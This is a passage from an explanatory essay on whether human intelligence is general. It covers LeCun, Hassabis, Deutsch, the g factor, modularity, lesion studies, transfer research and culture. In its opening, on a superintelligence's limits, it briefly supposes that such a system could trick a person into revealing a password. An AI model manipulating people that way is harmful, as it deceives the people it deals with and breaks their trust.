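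Erasing one bit of information in a computer takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature. If each of these guesses erased a single bit at the temperature of outer space, the search would use more energy than ten billion Suns give off in their lifetimes. A quantum computer could reduce the number of guesses to roughly 10^38, which is still far too many. A much more intelligent mind would face the same limits unless it found a weakness in the hash function.

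A superintelligence might find a weakness in secure hash functions, since nobody has proved that they have none. Experts can also be wrong about which problems are hard. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Even if that assumption is false, that doesn't mean anyone can reverse a hash.

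A machine might not need to reverse the hash to get someone's password. People choose passwords in predictable ways, so it could try a list of common ones. Guessing is hopeless only when the password is long and random, and even then the machine could trick the person into revealing it.

Genewein and colleagues list several other limits on any superintelligence:

- Physics: signals can't travel faster than light, and a finite region can hold only so much information.
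- Time: an experiment on a living body or an economy takes as long as it takes, unless someone can simulate it accurately enough.
- Building: moving matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter are impossible in a finite space.
- Ignorance: measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits prediction and control.
- Complexity: some problems need an impractical amount of computing in the worst case.
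- Logic: no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

These limits are real, but they often have little bearing on a particular task. A problem that is intractable in the worst case may be easy in the cases that come up. Arbital's example is protein folding. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is, in theory, extremely hard, but living things get by with proteins that reliably fold into some useful shape, whether or not it is the lowest-energy one. Similarly, a programmer can't determine for every possible program whether it stops, but can write programs that plainly do. Other limits can't be avoided this way. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, rule out perpetual motion machines. Genewein and colleagues say that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate.

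Serious accounts of superintelligence don't claim unlimited competence. Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Yudkowsky, who is much more worried about superintelligence than most, also expects it to be bounded, but he points out that the bounds could be very high. A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but an ordinary flame-retardant suit still wouldn't protect someone from it. He expects that no human could think of a better plan for getting what a superintelligence wants than the one it chooses. Limits that apply equally to people don't make this less likely.

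### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument over whether human intelligence is general became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast episode, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), that there was no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his reason was that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. We think of ourselves as general, he said, "but it's simply an illusion".

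LeCun's main example of a human limit was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they don't have the speed or memory to explore many sequences of moves. Machines could do calculus decades ago, yet robots still can't do physical tasks that any cat can. He argued that we find physical tasks easy because evolution prepared us for them, and that we mistake this ease for general intelligence.

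Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, but said the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, able in principle to run any program. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

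Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered a few months later. They denied confusing the two ideas and said that people have neither kind of intelligence. They consider it far from obvious that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, but argue that even if it is, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, people think their own intelligence is general because they can't see their blind spots.

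Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time, only seems good at chess because we compare him with other people. In their view, people in general are bad at chess. The best computers easily beat Carlsen, and writing a program that can do so is no longer very difficult.

The chess example shows how much what is possible in theory can differ from what is possible in practice. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone with a pencil, a lot of paper and a copy of its program could do the same calculations, but at one position a minute, they would need about 380 years to do one second of Deep Blue's work. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the comparison more carefully than either side does, by saying that people can't learn to match the best chess programs within the time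 limits of the game.

Being able to compute anything with unlimited time and memory is also too easy a standard. A home computer from the 1980s would meet it if someone kept adding memory, yet it had no general intelligence. The inventions Hassabis mentions, chess and airliners, are better evidence of general intelligence, because people created them in a limited time and without having evolved specifically to do so. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives similar examples. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface, but only people have outdone both, by building machines.

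Carlsen's losses to computers show that people can't reach the highest possible standard at chess, but not that people can learn only a narrow range of tasks. To show that, Goldfeder and colleagues would need tasks that people can hardly learn at all. They suggest one, navigating by echoes as bats do, but some blind people learn a modest version of this by clicking their tongues.

### Could another mind understand things we can't?

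The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand. A computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks a mind able to create new explanations is universal in a similar way. Another mind might think faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers. He concludes that no mind, artificial or alien, could be superior to ours in kind.

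One problem with Deutsch's argument is that someone can run a program without understanding it. A clerk could carry out every step of a program that proves a theorem without knowing what the theorem says. To show that people can understand everything, Deutsch also needs to show that they can come up with the right ideas, and the universality of computers doesn't establish that.

Yampolskiy takes the opposite view from Deutsch and quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming. Hamming suggested that since dogs can detect smells that we can't, and there are wavelengths of light that we can't see, perhaps "there are thoughts we cannot think". Deutsch's supporters could reply that instruments can detect those smells and wavelengths. But an instrument converts something we can't sense into something we can, such as a number on a dial, and it is unclear whether every thought has a version that a human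 could think.

If Deutsch is right, a mind that solved in a year what would take humanity a million years would differ from us only in degree, but we still couldn't compete with it. His claim is therefore compatible with every performance definition of superintelligence, since these definitions require only that the machine do better than we do.

Yampolskiy's own argument starts from a demanding definition. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He then lists things that AI can do and that he thinks no unaided person could learn to do efficiently:

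- estimating what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice;
- working out a password from the sound of typing;
- using a light bulb as a microphone;
- telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke.

If even one of these tasks is impossible for people to learn, people aren't general by this definition. To check, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person processes information when learning a task, then working out whether 120 years, a very optimistic lifespan, would be long enough to learn it.

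The examples are good evidence that the world contains useful patterns that people can't see. But the definition makes generality all or nothing, so one missing skill disqualifies a mind however many others it can learn. If for every finite machine there is something it can't learn but another machine could, then no finite machine is general by this standard either. Yampolskiy also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that the debate about how quickly one would lead to the other "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". But a definition can't determine how fast machines will improve, so if we use "AGI" this way, the question becomes how long it takes to get from human-level AI to AGI.

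### Counting all the possible tasks

LeCun offered a mathematical version of his argument in a 2019 interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He considered tasks that take a list of yes/no inputs and require a yes/no answer, such as recognising a letter in a grid of black and white pixels. With two inputs, there are four combinations, and each could have either answer, so there are 2^4 = 16 tasks. With three inputs, there are eight combinations and 2^8 = 256 tasks. With *n* inputs, there are 2^(2^*n*) tasks.

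The number of possible tasks grows extremely fast with the number of inputs. A ten-by-ten grid of pixels has 100 inputs, which allow 2^100 pictures, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A task can assign "yes" or "no" to each picture in any way. Almost every such task has no description shorter than the full list of its answers, so storing one takes about 1.3 × 10^30 bits. If a brain stores 10^15 bits, which is a rough guess, it falls short by a factor of about 10^15. LeCun used a million inputs, roughly the number of nerve fibres that leave one eye. He concluded that the visual part of the brain can compute only a minuscule share of the possible tasks, and that people are therefore "ridiculously specialized".

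The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every other mind too. A computer with a billion times the brain's memory would still fall short by a factor of about a million on a typical task with 100 inputs. The argument therefore proves that nothing finite is universal. It can't show that people are narrow, because by the same reasoning a machine that outdid us at everything we have ever tried would be narrow too.

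Nearly all of the tasks it counts are also tasks that nobody could want done. In a typical one, the correct answer for each picture is as arbitrary as a coin toss. Changing one pixel would change the correct answer half the time, and someone who had memorised a trillion answers would still have to guess the next one. Tasks with a pattern, such as deciding whether a picture shows a letter A, are rare.

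LeCun anticipated this reply. He said that we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension, and so don't notice how many there are. His example was a container of gas. We can measure its temperature and pressure, but a full description would give the position and motion of every molecule. Perhaps the molecules move in some highly structured way that we can't perceive. Yampolskiy's retina example shows that such hidden patterns do exist, but counting coin-toss tasks doesn't tell us how many there are. We have to find them one at a time, usually with the help of machines.

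LeCun's thought experiment from the same interview is more persuasive. He imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a fixed random order. The baby would receive all the same information, but he thought it would never learn to see as well as other people. Cells in the visual part of the brain connect mostly to their neighbours, which helps only if neighbouring fibres carry signals from neighbouring parts of the scene.

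This task is easy compared with a typical one in his count. A list showing where each fibre had gone would take up less than three megabytes. A scientist with recordings of the fibres could probably work out the order, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so their fibres would tend to be active together. If LeCun is right about the baby, human vision is specialised for a world in which nearby things are related. But a person could still use reasoning to solve a problem that their visual system couldn't solve by itself.

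### Solving everything up to a certain difficulty

No mind with limited resources can be good at everything. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a report from the Technical University of Valencia, instead defines generality as solving a wide range of tasks *up to some level of difficulty*. By this definition, a mind with limited resources can be general if it uses them to handle all the easier tasks instead of a few hard ones.

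When tasks differ in difficulty, we can't measure an agent's generality by how little its scores vary. Hernández-Orallo compares two agents that both average 0.8 over five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on all of them, while the other gets a perfect score on four and zero on the fifth. The first, whose scores vary less, seems more general. But someone who can do all the easy problems in a mathematics book and none of the hard ones has very uneven scores, yet isn't specialised in any topic.

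His solution is to plot the share of tasks an agent solves at each level of difficulty. The area under the curve is its *capability*. Its generality depends on how close the curve comes to a single step, with success at everything below some level and failure at everything above it. If ψ is the capability, and *m* is the area under the curve after multiplying its height at each point by the difficulty there, then:

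spread = √(2*m* − ψ²), and generality = 1 ÷ spread

Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond. Its capability is 5 and *m* is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half the tasks at every level up to 10. Its capability is also 5, but *m* is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. A third agent that solves everything up to 10 is twice as capable as the first and equally general.

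This measure separates range from level, which Carlsen's critics did not do. An agent that could do all of the most trivial tasks and nothing else would also have infinite generality, so the figure is of little use unless we also give the agent's capability.

The result depends on how we measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo allows testers to measure it either from the tasks themselves or from how well a population does on them. If the population is human, tasks count as easy when people find them easy, which makes people look more general than they might otherwise. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, gives an example of how peculiar to humans this kind of difficulty can be. People are good at finding a short route that visits every point on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point.

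A more neutral scale would rate each task by the least effort any method needs to solve it. On that scale, people fail at some easy tasks, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, and succeed at much harder ones, such as recognising a friend across a crowded street. Their success rate would fall gradually as difficulty rises, instead of dropping in one step, so their generality would be finite. It could still be much greater than a chess program's, which does one fairly hard thing extremely well and fails at nearly everything easier.

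## Is the human mind one general learner or a set of specialised ones?

The human mind seems to be partly general and partly specialised. Babies have specialised ways of handling objects and numbers from early on, and adults use the same few mental processes on tasks that have little else in common. Psychologists disagree about how much of human thinking is specialised. The *g* factor, often cited as proof of a single general ability, describes how people differ from one another, and several different kinds of mind could produce it.

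### How psychologists find the g factor

Spearman's evidence for *g* in 1904 included school marks. The correlation between pupils' marks in French and English was 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can predict, so the English marks predict about 45% of the variation in the French marks (0.67² ≈ 0.45).

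Spearman supposed that each mark depended partly on *g* and partly on something peculiar to the subject. If so, we can get the correlation between two subjects by multiplying their separate correlations with *g*, which psychologists call *loadings*. French also had a correlation of 0.67 with mathematics, and English had one of 0.64 with mathematics. Multiplying the two French correlations and dividing by the third cancels out the other subjects and leaves the square of the French loading:

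(0.67 × 0.67) ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.70, and √0.70 ≈ 0.84

The same method gives a loading of 0.80 for both English and mathematics.

Some set of loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations, so testing for a single factor requires a fourth subject. Musical ability had correlations of 0.57 with French and 0.51 with each of the other two. Dividing each correlation by the other subject's loading gives three estimates of music's loading: 0.68, 0.64 and 0.64. They nearly agree, as they should if one factor accounts for all the correlations.

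A single general factor fits larger sets of tests less well. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that scores on vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more closely with each other than with scores on rotating shapes in the mind. Psychologists now usually describe scores with several narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and use *g* for what those factors share. In a varied set of tests, *g* accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation between people.

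Any set of correlations that are all positive will yield a general factor, so *g* summarises the correlations without explaining them. If John has a better vocabulary than most people, he is probably also better than most at rotating shapes in his head, but it doesn't follow that he uses the same ability for both. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still be able to think but would have no *g*, because *g* describes differences between people.

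### Three explanations of the same correlations

The oldest explanation is that people differ in one underlying property that helps with every task. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck suggested the efficiency of signals between nerve cells. This is the simplest explanation, but after a century nobody has identified that property. One promising candidate is the condition of the brain's white matter, the nerve fibres that connect its regions, but Kovacs and Conway report that it explains only 10% of the variation in *g*.

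In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't involve a general ability. They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also have more kinds of plants and fish, the reason may be that the parts of the ecosystem support one another, rather than that a single "lake factor" improves them all. Mental abilities may likewise help one another grow, a process the researchers call *mutualism*. For example, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies, which in turn use memory more efficiently.

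In their model, each ability grows until it levels off. Its final level, *x*, is its own natural limit, *K*, plus some help from each of the other abilities:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here *M* is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i*. Suppose there are only two abilities, memory and reasoning, and each adds half its own level to the other. If both have a limit of 10, both end up at 20. If someone's limit for memory is 16 instead, their memory reaches 28 and their reasoning reaches 24, although their limit for reasoning is still 10.

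Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Each ability had its own limit, and the limits were uncorrelated. The final levels were also uncorrelated when the abilities didn't help one another, but when each helped every other with a strength of just 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the scores well. A second simulation, with correlated limits and no help between abilities, produced almost the same pattern, so someone who saw only the final scores couldn't have told which simulation they came from.

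High scorers in the mutualist population shared no single advantage. One might have an unusually high limit for memory and another for language, while a third might have no weak abilities.

A third explanation is that different tests use some of the same mental processes. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even if the mind consists of many unrelated processes, as long as each test uses a lot of them. If two tests each use ten equally important processes and have five in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5.

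Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a modern version of this idea. Some processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, are useful for many kinds of test, while others are useful only for verbal or only for spatial ones. The shared processes make scores on all the tests correlate, and, as Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain, the specialised ones make scores on similar tests cluster. Strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another, so a large vocabulary doesn't help someone who has forgotten the question.

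Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that, on this view, IQ is an index of several specific abilities. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) explain the difference between a cause and an index with thermometers and economic indexes. Temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, but an economic index summarises how companies are doing without causing their success.

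### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations can predict the same correlations among test scores from a single occasion, so collecting more of those scores won't show which is right. Their predictions differ more clearly about what happens when something changes.

| | One underlying ability | Mutualism | Overlapping processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early childhood | Abilities go together from the start | Abilities go together more as they develop | Abilities go together whenever tests share processes |
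| A lasting gain in one ability | Others improve only if the underlying ability did | Others improve later | Scores improve on tests that use the same processes |
| A small brain injury in an adult | Harms one narrow skill, or a little of everything | No clear prediction, since the model is about growth | Harms every test that needs the damaged process |

The evidence from childhood is disputed. Gilles Gignac found that *g* was about as strong in three-year-olds as in older children, and argued that this counts against mutualism. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that his main premise is wrong.

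In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017), Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues looked directly at whether vocabulary and reasoning help each other develop. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 about 18 months later. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more at puzzles with visual patterns, and those who started out better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model, in which each ability helps the other grow, fitted these changes much better than a model with a single underlying ability.

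But a result like this can appear even if neither ability helps the other. Suppose two teenagers get the same score for reasoning, but one has a much better vocabulary. Since people with better vocabularies tend to reason better, that teenager probably had a bad day and reasons better than the score suggests. Their reasoning score will tend to rise on the second test, and vocabulary will seem to have caused the improvement.

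In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) showed how much results can depend on the analysis. They simulated data with the same correlations as a study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren, whose researchers had concluded that reasoning and the ability to learn associations help each other grow. One analysis suggested that learning associations helped reasoning, two suggested effects in the opposite direction, and a fourth found none. A fifth model fitted the data well without any direct influence between the two abilities. Sorjonen and colleagues had earlier raised a similar objection to the study by Kievit and colleagues. These objections remove much of the best evidence for mutualism, but they don't refute it.

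Brain injuries are a problem for the idea that a single general ability, *g*, underlies all thinking. Kovacs and Conway note that injuries can damage spatial ability and spare verbal ability, or the reverse. Historical changes in test scores raise a similar problem. Scores on one set of visual puzzles rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. Defenders of *g* can consistently answer that these changes affected narrower abilities and left *g* unchanged, but that answer makes *g* harder to test.

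Jensen and Eysenck objected to Thomson's idea that some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although they should use few processes. They also argued that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are only modestly correlated, although the two tasks seem to share most of their ingredients. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust, and suggest that all three explanations may be partly true.

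### Modules and what babies know

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language rely on *modules*, which are fast, automatic systems that each deal with one kind of information. A module can't use what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads point outwards on one and inwards on the other. The lines still look unequal after you measure them and know they are the same length.

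Fodor didn't think the whole mind was modular. When people decide what to believe, anything they know could be relevant. For example, a detective might solve a murder by remembering a fact about tides. Fodor concluded that this kind of thinking isn't modular, and he later criticised psychologists who said it was.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby were among the leading proponents of the specialised view. They compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with a different tool for each problem that mattered to our ancestors. They mainly argued that a learner with no built-in guidance would face too many possibilities, and that different problems need different solutions, since good rules for choosing food would be bad ones for choosing a spouse. This is a strong argument against a completely blank mind, but a general learner could start with some useful preferences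 and knowledge without having a separate tool for every problem.

Babies do seem to have such a start. Researchers including Elizabeth Spelke call it *core knowledge*, and Chollet's list of human priors draws on their work. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second doll behind the screen as they watched. When the screen dropped, babies looked longer if there was only one doll, as if they had expected two.

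Critics replied that the babies may have looked longer at one doll because it was familiar. Wynn also found that they looked longer at three dolls than at two, which familiarity doesn't explain, but babies may look longer when there is more to see. Another objection is that a five-month-old has had time to learn a lot. Véronique Izard and colleagues answered this in 2009 by testing babies only a few days old. They heard groups of 4 or 12 sounds, and looked longer at pictures that showed the same number of objects.

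These studies suggest that some knowledge of number comes very early, but not that adults do arithmetic with a separate module. A newborn's sense of number is approximate, and exact procedures such as long division have to be learned. The same question arises for physical objects. *Distinct and shared neural resources* (2026) treats it as still open whether people reason about them with specialised or general mental resources.

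### Are people specially equipped to catch cheats?

The best-known evidence for a specialised reasoning module comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason invented in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back?

The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Typically only about one person in ten gets this right. But in 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave people a similar puzzle about a bar where beer drinkers must be over 19. The cards stood for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Nearly three-quarters correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

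People may have done better because they already knew about drinking laws. Cosmides (1989), in *The Logic of Social Exchange*, tested this with an unfamiliar rule: if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. In one version, cassava root was a prized food reserved for married men, who had tattoos. In another, the rule only described which men ate which foods. About 75% of people chose the right cards in the first version and about 21% in the second.

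Cosmides then reversed the rule, so that men with tattoos were entitled to eat cassava root. Logic now required people to check different cards, but most still looked for men who ate cassava root without a tattoo. They seemed to be looking for cheats rather than applying logic. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that evolution had given people a special ability to detect anyone who takes a benefit without meeting its conditions.

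One objection is that people also do well when nobody is cheating. They can easily check a rule such as "if you clean up spilt blood, you must wear gloves", where someone who breaks the rule takes a risk but gains nothing. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already suggested that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permission and obligation, which would cover both safety rules like this one and rules that people cheat on.

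Cosmides and Tooby replied that people have a separate system for hazards. In 2002 they and their colleagues described R.M., a patient with brain damage who got 70% of puzzles about precautions right but only 39% of those about cheating. Healthy people did about equally well on both. We would expect this gap if the two systems are separate, but R.M. is only one person and had extensive damage.

Fodor raised a different objection, which I find more convincing. In the letter puzzle, people have to work out whether a rule is *true*, while in the bar they only have to find out who is breaking a rule already in force. Because the tasks differ, a difference in success doesn't show that people used different modules. Dan Sperber and colleagues also found in 1995 that most people could solve versions with no cheating if the story made it obvious which combination would matter. The experiments show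 that a puzzle's subject strongly affects how well people reason, but not that evolution supplied a special mechanism for detecting cheats.

### Brain regions that work on many tasks

Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and the upper back of the brain, become more active during many kinds of demanding task. The neuroscientist John Duncan called them the *multiple-demand network*. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* describes the network as a leading candidate for the system that combines information from the senses, memory and attention. The network lies right beside areas that respond only to language.

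Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Studies of brain injuries are better evidence of that. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients. They used scans of healthy volunteers to map the multiple-demand and language systems, then estimated how much of each system every patient had lost. To estimate how far each patient's fluid intelligence had fallen, they compared the patient's scores on two sets of puzzles with the scores expected from the patient's age and performance on a word-reading test.

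Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30. Damage to the language system made no detectable difference (0.04). But language damage did predict worse performance when patients had to list words beginning with a given letter, with a correlation of −0.28, while multiple-demand damage did not. The brain therefore seems to have both a specialised system for language and a more general one for solving new problems. However, the correlation of −0.30 means that multiple-demand damage accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence the patients lost.

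A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), didn't find this effect. It tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on Raven's matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Among the 176 patients with brain scans, neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted scores. Damage to the front of the brain, especially on the right, did predict lower scores. Out of 12 puzzles, healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with left frontal injuries 7.7, and those with right frontal injuries 6.5.

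Woolgar and colleagues estimated the volume of the network each patient had lost, while Cipolotti and colleagues calculated the share of each injury that fell inside it. On the second measure, a tiny injury wholly inside the network counts as 100%, while a large one that destroys much more of the network may count as 30%. Only 23 of the 176 patients had no damage to the network, which made the comparison between patients with and without such damage less sensitive. So the negative result is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests.

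Even if Cipolotti and colleagues are right about the location, the regions they found may still serve many tasks, so the general system could be smaller than Duncan proposed. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025), a study of 247 patients, found that one right frontal network was important for spotting analogies, drawing logical conclusions and solving Raven's matrices.

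Studies of *g* itself have linked it to other parts of the brain. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), a study of 241 patients, tied *g* to a limited set of frontal and parietal regions and the connections between them. *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 473 patients, found the strongest links on the left side, towards the back of the brain. The choice of tests and patients probably explains some of the difference in findings. Sozer and colleagues calculated *g* from a broad set of tests, many of them verbal, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues used visual puzzles and excluded patients with language problems.

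Sozer and colleagues also mapped language, memory, speed and visual ability, and found that the maps overlapped less once they removed the effect of *g*. Specialised abilities can therefore look less distinct than they are if researchers don't account for what the tests share.

Fluid intelligence also does not cover everything that brain injuries can disrupt. *Binet's Error* describes the old puzzle that damage to the frontal lobes often leaves a patient's IQ unchanged. Duncan answers that IQ tests also measure acquired knowledge, which can survive the injury. But Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) note in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* that a loss of fluid intelligence predicts problems on several standard laboratory tasks but not on a task closer to everyday life.

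### Why doesn't chess make people better at maths?

If the mind has a general ability to learn, we might expect practice at one hard skill to help with others. Psychologists call this *far transfer* when the skills have little in common, and *near transfer* when they are similar.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have combined the results of many studies of far transfer. In 2016 they looked at 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. The children who took lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more in school subjects and mental tests than those who didn't, or about five IQ points. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another enjoyable activity, so the benefit may have come from the novelty and attention. In 2017 they found a smaller average effect for music lessons, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the better-designed studies tended to find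 smaller effects.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Gobet and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier analyses of training in chess, music, video games and memory. Memory training helped with other memory tasks. But after allowing for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimated far transfer (improvement on tasks unlike the trained one) was zero, whatever the participants' age.

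Research on experts suggests that their skill is specific to their field. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He had learned to recognise thousands of chess patterns, which would not help him with algebra.

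Weak transfer is compatible with a general ability to learn, because the ability can be general even if everything it produces is specific. Someone who learns Finnish won't get better at plumbing, but may use many of the same mental processes to learn both. Far-transfer studies test whether practice improves those processes or yields knowledge that is useful elsewhere. The test for a general ability to learn is whether one person can learn chess, Finnish and plumbing, and many people plainly could.

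The results do count against the idea that the mind is like a muscle that any hard exercise will strengthen. They also suggest that people usually learn more like Alice, who memorised routes, than like Beth, who studied the map. Schooling is a partial exception. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob analysed data from more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. But school teaches a wide range of subjects over many years, so the gain may come from a lot of near transfer.

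Mutualism can be compatible with weak transfer, though the two seem harder to reconcile because mutualism requires improvement in one ability to raise others. The effect can be small. With the strengths that van der Maas and colleagues used in their simulation, a lasting improvement in one ability would eventually raise each of the others by only a sixth as much. If training improved memory by half a standard deviation, reasoning would rise by about 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily go undetected in a study lasting a few weeks.

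### Comparing children with apes

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

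| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests | 74% | About a third | About a third |

The children did better than the chimpanzees on the social tests, but no better on the physical tests overall, and they were worse at using a stick to get food. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans start out with specialised skills for learning from other people, rather than more intelligence of every kind, and that these skills help them acquire everything else.

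Critics have pointed out that humans ran the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children had also grown up in human homes, where adults constantly point at things and demonstrate them. These differences could explain some of the social gap, though probably not all of it.

The children's age matters too. Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. At two, the children were ahead only on the social tests. By four, they were ahead on the physical tests as well, while the apes had barely improved. This could be because social learning comes first and helps with the rest, or because a more general ability to learn takes time to show.

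### Differences between people and differences between species

*g* describes what varies among the people who took the tests. What separates humans from chimpanzees may hardly vary among humans, so chimpanzees may not simply be very low on *g*. Nearly everyone has two legs, so the number of legs explains almost none of the difference in running speed between people, although it explains much of the difference between people and fish. Similarly, if every healthy person had an equally good mechanism for learning language, that mechanism would add nothing to *g*, even if it were the main reason why people can build aeroplanes and chimpanzees can't.

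A species could also have a *g* factor without having broad abilities. William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99 chimpanzees in 2014 and found that those who did well on some tasks tended to do well on others, so chimpanzees may have a *g* factor. This is uncertain, because Herrmann and colleagues had found no single factor in either chimpanzees or children in 2010. But if chimpanzees do have one, it clearly doesn't give them abilities anywhere near as broad as ours.

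*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that *g* shows that human abilities are correlated, not that humans are good at everything. A commenter suggests that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module may be a "skill acquisition module", which isn't intelligent by itself but builds specialised skills. This would explain the range of things people can learn and the weakness of far transfer. The commenter adds that people may still be limited to subjects they can translate into forms of thought that come naturally to them, such as pictures or stories.

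### How much of human breadth comes from culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe much of their success to knowledge built up over generations, and less to individual cleverness than they think. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships to look for a passage through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. Despite having years to think, the sailors didn't work out how to hunt seals through the ice or make proper winter clothes.

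Some of this knowledge would be very hard for one person to discover. Bitter cassava contains chemicals that release cyanide. People in the Amazon remove these chemicals by scraping, grating, washing and boiling the root, and by leaving part of it to stand for two days. Boiling alone gets rid of the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so someone experimenting by themselves would probably skip the other steps, and the slow poisoning that followed might take years to appear. People stay healthy because they copy the whole procedure, often without knowing why it works.

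The obvious reply is that culture needs learners who can absorb it. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers, later learned to communicate with hundreds of symbols, so upbringing makes a difference. But no ape has come close to learning what an ordinary child learns in the same surroundings.

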